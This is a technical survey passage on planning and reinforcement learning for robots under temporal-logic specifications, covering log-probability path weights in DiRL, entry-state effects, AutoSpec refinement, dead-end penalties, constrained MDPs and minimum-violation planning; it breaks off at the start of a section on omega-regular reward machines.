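Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a route with two subtasks that each succeed with probability 0.90, or by one with three subtasks that each succeed with probability 0.95. It has to complete every subtask on its route, so the probabilities multiply. Shortest-path algorithms add weights, but a logarithm turns products into sums, so an edge with success probability p gets the weight −log p.

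| Route | Success probability | Path weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two subtasks at 0.90 | 0.90² = 0.81 | 2 × 0.105 = 0.211 |
| Three subtasks at 0.95 | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 3 × 0.051 = 0.154 |

The longer route is safer and has the lower weight. A path with weight c succeeds with probability exp(−c). A subtask that always succeeds has weight 0, and one that never succeeds has infinite weight. No weight is negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm applies. It settles vertices in order of their distance from the start and never revises a settled distance, because a detour through a more distant vertex cannot be shorter.

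Success probabilities can be multiplied even if the subtasks aren't independent, as long as the second subtask's probability is its success rate among runs that have already completed the first.

### Adding failure probabilities

A cruder method adds the failure probabilities. For the route with three subtasks, this gives 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, while the true probability of failure is 1 − 0.857 = 0.143. The sum is never too low, because the probability that at least one subtask fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

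For example, suppose a robot has to respect three safety rules and breaks each of them in 5% of its runs. It fails in 5% of runs if the same runs break all three rules, and in 15% if no run breaks more than one. Multiplying the three success rates of 0.95 gives a failure rate of 14.3%, which is too low in the second case, whereas the sum of 15% is a valid upper bound in both. The sum also makes it easy to set targets. If a task with ten subtasks may fail at most 5% of the time, keeping each subtask's failure rate at or below 0.5% is enough.

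Adding up failure probabilities (1 − p) ranks paths nearly the same way as adding up −log p when every failure probability is small, because −log p is close to 1 − p for p near 1. When subtasks are unreliable, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a path with one subtask at p = 0.50 has a failure sum of 0.50, and a path with two subtasks at p = 0.72 has a sum of 0.56. The sums favor the first path, but the second succeeds more often (0.72² ≈ 0.518).

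### SPECTRL and the abstract graph

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, use the logarithmic weights in a learning algorithm called DiRL. Its tasks come in SPECTRL, a small specification language with four constructs:

- achieve b: reach a state where b holds.
- φ ensuring b: satisfy φ and stay in states where b holds throughout.
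- φ₁; φ₂: satisfy φ₁, then φ₂.
- φ₁ or φ₂: satisfy at least one of the two.

The parcel task becomes "(achieve pick-up; achieve delivery) ensuring dry". "Dry" has to be its own basic fact because SPECTRL conditions allow "and" and "or" but not "not". Unlike the "until" formula, this specification also bans wet floor at the moment of delivery. A run satisfies a SPECTRL specification as soon as some finite beginning of the run does, so the language can't express endless tasks such as patrols. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) still uses SPECTRL.

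DiRL translates the specification into an abstract graph whose vertices are regions of the state space and whose edges are subtasks. "Achieve b" produces a start vertex, a vertex for the region where b holds, and an edge between them. "Ensuring b" adds b to every edge as a safety condition. A semicolon connects the end of one graph to the first subtasks of the next, and "or" merges the start vertices of two graphs. The graph has no cycles and at most one more vertex than the specification has operators. A run satisfies the specification exactly when it follows a path through the graph to a final vertex and obeys the safety conditions along the way.

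The paper's main example has nine rooms in a square. A robot starts in the bottom-left room, must reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and must then reach the top-right room, avoiding an obstacle throughout. The abstract graph has four vertices and four edges. Its structure comes from the specification alone and doesn't show the walls that block the direct route from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, so the edge weights have to reflect them.

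### Training policies during the search

One could train a policy for every edge, estimate each success probability by running the policy, and then apply Dijkstra's algorithm. This wastes training on edges that no good route uses. It also doesn't specify where each policy should start during training. The policy for leaving the top-left room should be trained from the places where the robot will enter that room, and those depend on the policy that brings it there.

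DiRL deals with both problems by training an edge only when the search needs its weight:

1. It picks the unprocessed region with the lowest path weight from the start.
2. It runs the trained policies along that path and records the states in which the robot enters the region.
3. For each edge that leaves the region, it trains a neural network from those entry states, estimates the success probability by sampling, and takes the negative logarithm as the weight.
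4. It repeats these steps until it picks a final region, and then returns the policies along the path to it.

The robot runs the returned policies one after another and switches whenever it enters the next region.

Suppose the robot in the nine-room environment reaches the top-left room with probability 0.90 (weight 0.105) and the bottom-right room with probability 0.97 (weight 0.030). DiRL processes the bottom-right room first. It trains a policy to go from there to the top-right room, but the walls limit the policy's success probability to 0.01, so the weight of the whole path is 4.64. The top-left room is now the nearest unprocessed region. If the policy from there to the top-right room succeeds with probability 0.95, the path through the top-left room has weight 0.157. The top-right room is then the nearest unprocessed region, and the search ends with the route through the top-left room.

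DiRL trains with rewards that grow as the robot gets closer to the target region. It also needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited. Without one, the learner has to repeat all the earlier subtasks to get back to a region, and try again whenever one of them fails.

### What the path weight guarantees

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues prove that the returned policy satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c), where c is the weight of its path. In the example above, this bound is exp(−0.157), or about 0.855.

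The proof is about runs in which the robot completes the path's edges in order, starting each subtask as soon as it first completes the previous one. The probability of such a run is the success probability of the first edge, times that of the second edge from the states where the first one ended, and so on. DiRL trains and tests each edge from exactly those states, so multiplying the edges' success probabilities gives the correct probability, exp(−c).

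The theorem gives only a lower bound because runs it doesn't count can also satisfy the specification. A robot heading for the top-left room may stray into the bottom-right one and still reach the top-right room. A run can also succeed on a later attempt. For example, one edge might lead to room A without restrictions, and the next from A to B without touching the carpet. If the robot enters A, steps onto the carpet, returns to A and then drives to B without touching it again, the run satisfies the graph. The calculation counts this run as a failure because it evaluates the second edge from the robot's first arrival in A.

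The bound applies to the true edge probabilities, but the algorithm uses estimates of them. With 600 test runs, an estimate near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.012. The theorem also does not establish whether some other policy would do much better.

van Rijn (2023), in *Combining Multi-Objective Planning with Reinforcement Learning to Solve Complex Tasks*, tested how well such products predict success when the environment is random. The test used a grid of nine rooms with randomly moving obstacles and 68 subtasks, each leading from one fixed location to another. Van Rijn estimated each subtask's success rate from 600 runs, multiplied the rates along 22 plans, and then ran each plan 600 times from start to finish. The predicted and measured rates never differed by more than 0.05, although the measured rate was the lower one for 15 of the 22 plans. The fixed locations probably helped,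 since only the obstacles' positions could vary at the start of a subtask.

### How DiRL performed

In 2021, DiRL learned much longer tasks than five other methods could: an earlier algorithm for SPECTRL, a method based on another temporal logic, two methods based on reward machines, and R-AVI, a planner over regions introduced in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2020).

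In the nine rooms, most methods did reasonably well on simple tasks, such as reaching one of two corners. Two tasks required the robot to choose a first corner and then continue to the top-right room. The only competitor to learn either was R-AVI, which learned the version without an obstacle. In a building with 16 rooms, the five test tasks had abstract graphs with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 edges. DiRL learned all five, while no competitor learned a task with more than four edges. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, as expected if each subtask takes about the same effort to learn. DiRL also learned all five tasks when some doors were blocked.

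The third environment was a simulated robot arm with a 25-dimensional state. The arm had to move its gripper to a block, grasp the block, lift it and carry it to a target. In the hardest of the three versions, the arm had to choose between two pairs of targets and visit both targets in the chosen pair. DiRL learned all three versions, and the competing methods made little progress.

These results show that splitting a task into short subtasks makes long tasks learnable, but they are weaker evidence about risk. The 2021 paper describes each move in the rooms as having a single outcome, while Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation adds random noise to every move. In either case, a robot that drifts a little can usually correct its course. Van Rijn later tested an adapted DiRL in a four-room grid with moving obstacles and a budget of one million training steps per task. It solved four of the five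 tasks but not the longest, for which it had to divide the budget among six subtasks. Van Rijn's own method, which used 20 smaller subtasks defined by hand, had a higher success rate on all five.

### Where the previous subtask leaves the agent

Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that each edge has a fixed weight. In DiRL, an edge's weight depends on the states from which the agent starts the subtask, and those depend on the path it took to get there. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their search order as an effective heuristic.

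Suppose two routes lead into the same room. Route 1 reaches it with probability 0.95, but through a door from which the next subtask succeeds with probability 0.50. Route 2 reaches it with probability 0.90, through a door from which the next subtask succeeds with probability 0.95.

| Route | Reaches the room | Next subtask from there | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

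When DiRL processes the room, it compares only the weights up to that point, 0.051 and 0.105. It keeps route 1 and trains the next policy from route 1's door, so it does not detect that the same subtask is easy from the other door. The theorem still holds, since the returned policy succeeds with probability at least 0.475, but the other route would have allowed 0.855.

The optimality proof for Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that if the best route to the goal passes through a room, its first part can be replaced by the best route to that room. This assumption fails here because the replacement makes the rest of the task harder. A search could avoid the error by keeping every path to a region separate, with its own entry states and policies, but the number of paths grows exponentially. A task with ten successive choices between two regions has 1,024 paths, although its abstract graph has only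 38 edges.

Training a single edge has the same weakness. If one policy can choose between the two doors, training it to reach the room as often as possible favours the door with probability 0.95, even if the graph has only one path for the search to select.

The weights add correctly when the chance of completing each subtask is the same from every state in which the agent might start it. This is true of the parcel corridor, where each region is a single cell. Fetching the parcel has weight 0.105 and delivering it has weight 0, so the total is 0.105, which corresponds to the correct success probability of 0.9. The condition is also nearly true when regions are narrow, as in van Rijn's grid. In a large room, or for a robot whose speed and direction matter, the chance of success can vary widely between starting states.

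### Plans that branch

DiRL returns one path through the graph, and the robot follows it whatever happens. Suppose a hall has two exits, and in each run exactly one is open, with equal probability. The robot can see which one is open when it enters the hall. A path through either exit succeeds half the time, while a policy that chooses after looking succeeds every time.

No choice of weights for these edges can fix this, because each weight averages over runs in which the robot should do different things. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. A planner could branch if it chose the next edge based on the exact state in which the agent enters a region, but with continuous states it would need a value for each of infinitely many entry states.

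### Planning for the worst entry state

R-AVI, the earlier planner over regions, uses the worst case over all entry states. For each region and each policy that leaves it, R-AVI computes the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the next region over all starting states in the current one, discounted for the time the policy takes. It then runs value iteration with the lowest values, which gives a lower bound that is valid wherever the agent enters.

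In the example with two doors, the worst-case success probability for the next subtask is 0.50. Ignoring discounting, the lower bounds are 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 for route 1 and 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 for route 2, so the planner still picks the wrong route. It can find the better one only if the designer splits the room into two regions, one for each door. Jothimurugan and colleagues recommend regions that are bottlenecks, such as doorways, and whose states are similar. Even a doorway may not be enough, because in their example a robot that can't reverse finds the next room easy to reach if it enters the doorway facing right and hard if it faces left. Giving every heading its own region would require infinitely many regions.

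They also bound how much the worst-case plan can lose. Let N be the number of regions, γ the discount factor, ε_T the largest difference between the highest and lowest probability for any region and policy, and ε_R the same difference for rewards. If Nε_T is less than 1 − γ, the plan's expected reward is within

((1 − γ) ε_R + N ε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − N ε_T))

of the best plan that uses the same subtask policies. This is a demanding condition. With ten regions, γ = 0.9, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.001, the bound is 1.11, which is useless if the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With ε_T = 0.0001, it falls to 0.10. The theorem is more useful as advice on how to choose regions than as a guarantee for a particular robot. The 2020 paper also offers a practical variant that alternates between planning and re-estimating the probabilities under the current plan, without a guarantee.

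### Teaching each subtask to end well

Another remedy changes what each policy learns. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) consider a small racing car that has to drive any track built from five kinds of segment. If the car learns each segment separately, it can finish a turn close to a wall and facing it, which makes the next segment almost impossible.

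They treat training as a game against an opponent who chooses the next segment. When the car finishes a segment in state s, its policy receives the value of s for the worst possible next segment:

V(s) = min over next subtasks σ of V(s, σ).

A policy trained this way gives up some reliability or speed now if that leaves the car in a better position. In the example with two doors, a policy that could use either one would compare 0.95 × 0.50 with 0.90 × 0.95 and choose the second door. For finite models, repeated updates provably converge to the value of the game, which is a lower bound on the car's expected discounted reward on every possible track. The updates for different segments can run in parallel. The method outperformed its competitors on both the car and a set of rooms.

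However, the method is pessimistic about the task. The opponent may choose a sequence that the actual specification never requires, and the policy then prepares for that sequence and does worse on the ones that do occur. The method also maximises a discounted reward, which is not the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the specification.

One can also prove a lower bound on each edge's success probability that holds from every state in the edge's starting region. If each subtask has a proven success probability of at least 0.95 from wherever the previous one may end, a path of three succeeds with probability at least 0.857, and the edge weights can be added without further conditions. CLAPS, a 2023 method by Žikelić and others, learns neural-network policies with formal guarantees for SPECTRL tasks. A proven bound cannot exceed the success probability from the worst state in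 the region, so large, varied regions are a problem here too.

### Changing the graph

If a region mixes good and bad entry states, the region itself may need to change. AutoSpec, a method introduced in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025), automates this. It runs on top of a learner such as DiRL and finds edges whose success rate stays below a chosen threshold. For each one, it tries four procedures in turn (SeqRefine, AddRefine, PastRefine and OrRefine), keeps the first that raises the edge's success rate above the threshold, and trains again.

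The procedures use data from the agent's own runs. SeqRefine has two parts, one for the target region and one for the safety condition, and both use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each procedure in a nine-room building designed to have the matching flaw:

| Procedure | Change to the graph | Flaw in the test | Success rate |
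|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine (target) | Shrinks the target region to the convex hull of the states reached in it | Part of the goal region is a trap | 15% → 85% |
| SeqRefine (safety) | Bans the convex hull of the last states before violations | The shortest route has a dangerous narrow passage | 30% → 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | The route is too long for one policy | 20% → 90% |
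| PastRefine | Separates good starting states from bad ones with a flat boundary and keeps the good ones | The goal is unreachable from some starting states | 40% → 80% |
| OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region that has an edge to the target | The direct way is blocked | 0% on the direct way; the detour works |

PastRefine addresses the entry-state problem most directly because it splits a region according to what happens next, but it can use only the states in its data. In the example with two doors, DiRL would start every run of the next subtask at route 1's door, so the data would contain nothing about the better door.

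Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original one. Smaller target regions and stricter safety conditions only rule out runs, and a waypoint adds a requirement. A detour still leads from the old edge's source to its target under the old safety condition, so it also satisfies the old edge.

This guarantee prevents AutoSpec from making a task easier by changing what counts as success. It doesn't ensure that the new specification is good, since a specification that no run can satisfy would also meet it. Because the refined specification accepts no additional runs, the best achievable satisfaction probability can't rise, so refinement can help only by making a good policy easier to find. Another problem is that if successful runs end on both sides of a trap, the convex hull of their end states includes the trap.

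In a building with 100 rooms and a task with two either-or choices, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from nearly 0 to about 60%. When the researchers randomised the doors and regions, DiRL reached about 20% alone and, with AutoSpec, about 60% according to the paper's main text or 50% according to its appendix. Average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also improved results for a simulated robot arm that had to get around an invisible wall.

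These rates are products of the edge success rates along the best path, not measurements of complete runs. They are accurate only if the test runs for each edge start where the previous edge's runs end. In the 100-room test, the building's layout is random but the outcomes of individual moves are not, so the test mainly shows that refinement helps an agent navigate.

AutoSpec depends heavily on the learner it uses. When Ambadkar and colleagues replaced DiRL with LSTS, which spreads its training over all edges at once, the agent never reached three of the regions in the 100-room task. Without a successful run into those regions, AutoSpec had no data to refine the edges with.

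## Can a policy be both cheap and likely to succeed?

The weights on a task graph can also represent energy, time or penalties. These quantities add up along a path, so they need no logarithm. They are difficult to weigh against the probability of success, and the first problem is deciding how much energy, time or penalty to assign to a failed run.

Suppose each move uses one unit of the parcel robot's energy, and a policy's expected cost is the average energy it uses per run. A delivery takes three moves, but in one run out of ten the robot slides onto the wet floor on its first move. If it then keeps moving forever towards a goal it can no longer reach, that run uses infinite energy, which makes the average infinite too. No policy in the corridor is certain to succeed, so they all have infinite expected cost, and we can't rank them by it.

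If the count stops at failure, the average is finite but misleading. The best policy then averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A policy that fetches the parcel and then drives straight onto the wet floor never delivers it, yet its average is about a third lower, at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

Counting only the successful runs doesn't solve the problem either. In the building with five doors and harmless failures, a robot that keeps trying always gets through and needs 6.25 tries on average. A robot that gives up after its first failed try needs only 5 tries in its successful runs, but two-thirds of its runs fail.

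### Putting a price on failure

The stochastic shortest path problem is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Its standard form assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) works out how to handle unavoidable dead ends.

One answer is to assign a finite penalty D to failure. In one example, a traveller with an expensive concert ticket can charter a jet or take a cheap flight with a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

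Simply charging D at every dead end has an odd side effect. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is D + ε, so the state ranks below a dead end although the goal is still within reach. Raising D doesn't help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and give up anywhere:

J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) J(s′)] },

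where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from s and c(s, a) is the cost of an action. Giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal at price D, so the standard algorithms still apply.

The penalty controls the probability of success only indirectly. Suppose the penalty D is 4, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. The first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second, so the planner may choose either. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the optimal policies are the most likely to succeed. They know of no principled way to choose D, but they find a suitable value easy to guess in practice. D = 500 was enough in all 21 of their benchmark problems.

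The other answer ranks the two aims directly. For climbers on Mount Everest no finite price is high enough, so the planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and then, among the policies that achieve this maximum, minimises the expected cost of the runs that reach it. Giving up on expensive runs no longer pays, because it lowers the probability. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s.
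2. Discard the dead ends and every action that falls short of P*.
3. Replace each transition probability P(s, a, s′) with P(s, a, s′) P*(s′) / P*(s), which is its probability given that the run eventually succeeds.
4. Solve the result as an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem.

For a door that can jam, P* is 0.94 in front of the door and 1 behind it. Step 3 raises the probability that a try opens the door from 0.8 to 0.85 and leaves the probability that nothing happens at 0.15, so a successful run needs 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18 tries on average. Five such doors take about 5.9 tries, fewer than the 6.25 for five doors that never jam, because runs with more tries are more likely to jam and be left out of the average. An average over only successful runs therefore means little without the success rate.

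The first step also identifies the dead ends, which are the states where P* is 0. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) gets the same result by assigning a cost of −1 to entering the goal and 0 to every other step. In experiments by Kolobov and colleagues, however, planning with a fixed penalty was at least ten times faster than the direct ranking.

### Why a weighted sum does not enforce a threshold

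Often the requirement is a minimum reliability. Suppose a task must succeed with probability at least 0.85, and the robot can take one of two routes. It incurs the cost of the route it takes whether or not it succeeds.

| Route | Cost | Success probability | Cost + 50 × (−ln probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.81 | 18.5 |
| B | 12 | 0.857 | 19.7 |

A planner that minimises the sum in the last column picks route A and breaks the requirement. It picks route B only if the multiplier exceeds about 70, which is the extra cost of 4 divided by 0.057, the difference between the two logarithmic weights. The sum does not include the required 0.85, so to find a multiplier that enforces it, the designer has to know the costs and probabilities of the competing policies. Working those out is most of the original problem.

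Sometimes no multiplier gives the right route the best weighted sum. If we add a route C that costs 15 and succeeds with probability 0.95, route B is still the cheapest single route that meets the requirement. But B has a better sum than A only for multipliers above 70, and a better sum than C only for multipliers below 29, so B is never the best of the three. Using a finite penalty for failure has the same weakness, because it also amounts to a weighted sum of the cost and the probability of failure.

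Costs attached to single states can favour a policy that never satisfies the specification. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer that has to send a packet without interference. On one path, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals it with probability p, and otherwise it arrives untouched. Only the second path can satisfy the specification. If R is the recurring cost after the packet arrives and S the recurring cost after it is stolen, the long-run average cost is R for the first path and pS + (1 − p)R for the second. The second is lower only if R exceeds S, so the designer would have to penalise receiving the packet more than losing it.

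### Linear programs over visit counts

A constrained MDP keeps the threshold separate from the cost. When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves it. Each unknown x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For every state s, the expected number of actions taken there must equal the expected number of arrivals, plus 1 if s is the starting state.

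At the door that can jam, the only action is to try again, so x = 1 + 0.15x, which gives x ≈ 1.18. The robot gets through with probability 0.8x ≈ 0.94 and jams the lock with probability 0.05x ≈ 0.06. Both the success probability and the expected cost are linear in the visit counts, so the whole problem becomes:

- minimise Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)
- subject to the balance equations, x(s, a) ≥ 0, and Σ x(s, a) P(s, a, goal) ≥ 0.85.

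The solution determines the policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the counts for all actions in s.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) extends this approach to several LTL formulas, each with its own minimum probability. As with a single formula, the problem reduces to reaching suitable end components. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. Visit counts can be infinite, for example if the parcel robot drives back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore first transform the MDP so that the balance equations have a finite solution.

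### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the required probability of success on routes A and B is 0.83 instead of 0.85. A policy that always takes the same route has to take B, at a cost of 12. The linear program finds a policy with a lower expected cost by choosing between the routes at random. If the robot chooses B with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.047x, which reaches 0.83 at about x = 0.42. The expected cost is then 8 + 4 × 0.42 ≈ 9.7.

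Randomising also explains what happened to route B when C was available. A robot that takes A five times out of seven and C the other two times succeeds with probability 0.85 at an expected cost of 10, while B costs 12.

A coin toss is acceptable if only the average matters, as it may for a company that makes thousands of deliveries. But a customer who was promised a 0.83 chance of success gets 0.81 whenever the coin selects route A. If the promise has to hold after the toss, the policy must be deterministic, and a linear program is no longer enough to find it.

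Etessami and colleagues give an example with two goals and three actions. The first action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal 2. The second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal 1. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. If the policy must reach goal 1 with probability at least 0.55, the first action is the only single action that qualifies, and it never reaches goal 2. Choosing the first and third actions with equal probability reaches goal 1 with probability 0.55 and goal 2 with probability 0.25.

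The best achievable combinations of the two probabilities form a Pareto curve, on which raising one probability means lowering the other. Even with two goals, the number of corners on this curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues therefore approximate the curve to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε.

When outcomes are certain, a planner can compare whole plans instead. Amorese and Lahijanian (2023), in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, consider a robot cook that could save time by preparing dishes together but would then serve customers out of order. Their search returns every plan that cannot be improved on either time or order without getting worse on the other. With random outcomes, a plan's cost and the order of the dishes would vary from run to run, so the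 planner would have to compare distributions.

Reinforcement learning usually uses a discounted version of the constrained problem. In what Manganaris and colleagues give as the standard form, the agent maximises its expected discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted constraint cost below a limit. This limit does not set a minimum probability of satisfying the specification. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the limit is 0.1. A policy that is certain to violate the specification at step 230 has a discounted cost of about 0.099, so it meets the constraint.

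*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted constrained MDP to handle several LTL constraints at once. It combines their violation costs into a single cost using fixed weights. The constraint limits only this weighted sum, so a policy can break one rule more often if it breaks another less often.

### Average cost per cycle

An endless task has an infinite total cost even if nothing goes wrong, so the planner needs an average. Ding and colleagues keep the kind of formula that Smith and colleagues used for certain outcomes, "G F π and ψ", where each visit to a π state (an upload point, say) completes a cycle. They minimise the long-run expected cost per cycle:

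lim sup as N → ∞ of E[(cost of the first N steps) / (number of cycles in those steps)].

They count one extra cycle from the start, so that the denominator is never 0. The more familiar average cost per step would favour the wrong policies. If waiting costs 1 per step and driving costs 5, a robot that waits forever has the lowest cost per step but never uploads anything.

Ding and colleagues compare only policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1, and assume that such a policy exists. If some runs stopped completing cycles, the average would be infinite, as in the stochastic shortest path problem with dead ends. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy only under heavy restrictions.

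Svoreňová, Černá and Belta (2013) remove these restrictions in *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints*. In each accepting end component, they eliminate the states where π doesn't hold, one at a time, and combine the actions that lead into and out of each eliminated state. Every step in the reduced component completes a cycle, so the standard method for minimizing cost per step gives the lowest cost per cycle, V*. They then solve a stochastic shortest path problem to determine which end components the robot should head for.

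The lowest-cost behaviour inside an end component may never visit an accepting state, so the robot works in rounds. In round i, it first drives to an accepting state, then follows the lowest-cost policy for enough cycles that the detour adds at most 1/i to the average cost per cycle. As i grows, the average cost approaches V*, and the robot still visits accepting states infinitely often. Because the rounds keep getting longer, the policy generally needs unlimited memory.

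In the paper's example, a robot has to keep doing jobs and reporting to its base, with at least one job between reports. The cost per job is 40.5 under the optimal policy and 50.5 under the one the 2011 algorithm finds. In five simulations of 100 rounds each, the optimal policy averaged 40.56.

The saving comes from reporting less often. Under the original schedule, the robot does at least 5,000 jobs in round 100 before its next report. Svoreňová and colleagues shorten this by ending round i once its average cost is within 2/i of the optimum, and the median round then had only 14 jobs. But the formula requires only that there be infinitely many reports, so a cost-minimising policy can still lower its cost by spacing them out. A designer who wants regular reports has to add that requirement to the formula or the cost.

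### The cheapest of the most reliable policies

Both average-cost methods need a known model and a task that some policy can complete with certainty. Voloshin and colleagues drop both requirements. Let Π_max be the set of policies with the highest satisfaction probability. They look for the policy in Π_max that minimises

J + λg,

where J is the expected cost until the run settles into a region it never leaves, g is the long-run average cost per step, and λ ≥ 0 sets their relative importance. Both costs count only runs that satisfy the formula.

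A lower cost can therefore never make up for a lower probability of success. Among the three routes, this objective selects C, which has a success probability of 0.95, and would still select it if its cost were 1,000. The drawback of any strict ranking is that even the smallest gain in probability outweighs any increase in cost.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- The learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state.
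- It knows a lower bound β > 0 on the minimum transition probability.
- Every action has a strictly positive cost.

It first samples each action often enough to learn which transitions are possible, then uses these to compute the accepting end components. It then finds a low-cost policy inside each component and a low-cost route to them. To keep dead ends from making costs infinite, it caps the cost of any state at V̄/ε_φ, where ε_φ is the tolerated error in the probability of success. This cap is another finite penalty, but here the paper shows how to choose V̄ so that the probability of success takes priority over cost.

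With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within ε_φ of the highest satisfaction probability and within ε_V of the optimal cost (multiplied by the satisfaction probability). Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples for each state and action is at most of the order of

1/β + (1/ε_V²) × [ |S|² V̄⁴ / (c_min² ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σ |A_i|² c_max² / (1 − Δ_i)² ].

Here |S| is the number of product states, |A_i| is the size of the i-th accepting end component, and c_min and c_max bound the cost of an action. Δ_i is close to 1 if the robot's starting state in the component affects which states it is likely to be in long afterwards. If V̄ stays fixed, halving ε_φ multiplies the middle term by 16.

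The returned policy may have to be slightly random. Suppose a robot can circle in a loop at a cost of 4 per step, but has to leave the loop to visit an accepting state, and some steps of that detour cost 7. Circling forever has the lowest average cost but violates the formula. If the robot takes the detour with a small probability η each time, it visits the accepting state infinitely often, and its average cost approaches 4 as η approaches 0. Svoreňová and colleagues achieve roughly the same result with unlimited memory instead of randomness. With either method, the gaps between visits to the accepting state can become very long. Voloshin and colleagues note that a robot walking between an office and a coffee room may take exponentially long to complete a single loop. They suggest adding time limits to the formula, or using costs that favour frequent visits.

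In one test of the method, an agent playing Pacman had to collect food and always avoid a ghost. The theory requires about 350 samples per state and action to find the end components alone, but the agent had a good policy after 11. The method also learned to drive a car up a hill in a discretised model, where the Q-learning method used for comparison failed without intermediate rewards. The satisfaction probability approached 1 in both tests, so neither shows how the method handles a task where some risk is unavoidable.

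### Weights on the automaton

All these methods attach costs to the robot's actions. A designer can also put weights on the automaton to express how bad it is to break a particular rule. This is useful if no policy can obey every rule, as when a car has to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle.

In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each LTL rule a reward and look for the plan whose satisfied rules have the highest total reward. They build one weighted Büchi automaton for all the rules and search its product with the environment once, rather than running up to 2^n searches to test every subset of n rules.

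The choice of rewards determines whether the ranking is strict. With rewards of 4, 2 and 1, the most important rule outweighs the other two together, but with rewards of 3, 2 and 2, the two minor rules together outweigh it.

Tůmová and colleagues assume that every move has a certain outcome. They mention an earlier method for MDPs that weights each reward by the probability of satisfying its rule. Under that method, even widely spaced rewards do not rank the rules strictly. Suppose the reward is 100 for avoiding a collision and 1 for staying in lane. If outcomes are certain, the planner will never choose a collision to stay in lane. If they are random, it will allow up to one percentage point of extra collision risk to be certain of staying in lane.

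*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) compiles ranked preferences into a weighted automaton for use in an MDP. Its language adds an operator to LTLf that means "the first if possible, otherwise the second". With n ranked options, a run that achieves option k gets a dissatisfaction score of k/(n + 1), and a run that achieves none gets 1. The weights along the automaton's run add up to k, and the planner minimises the expected score in the product of the MDP and the automaton.

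Suppose a courier robot should deliver a parcel to an office, or failing that leave it at the front desk, or failing that bring it back. These outcomes score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and losing the parcel scores 1, with lower scores being better. A policy that reaches the office with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses the parcel has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55. Leaving the parcel at the desk every time scores 0.5, so the planner chooses the desk. It would attempt the office only if the chance of success exceeded two-thirds. The user specified only the order of the outcomes, and the two-thirds threshold comes from the equal spacing of the scores.

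Li and colleagues also describe a 2015 method by Lacerda and others that avoids such exchange rates. It maximises the probability of completing the task, then the expected progress towards completion, and only then minimises cost.

### A Büchi goal first, reward second

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) apply the strict ranking to model-free learning in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*. They mark some of a reward machine's transitions as accepting. The agent must first maximise the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and then maximise its discounted reward.

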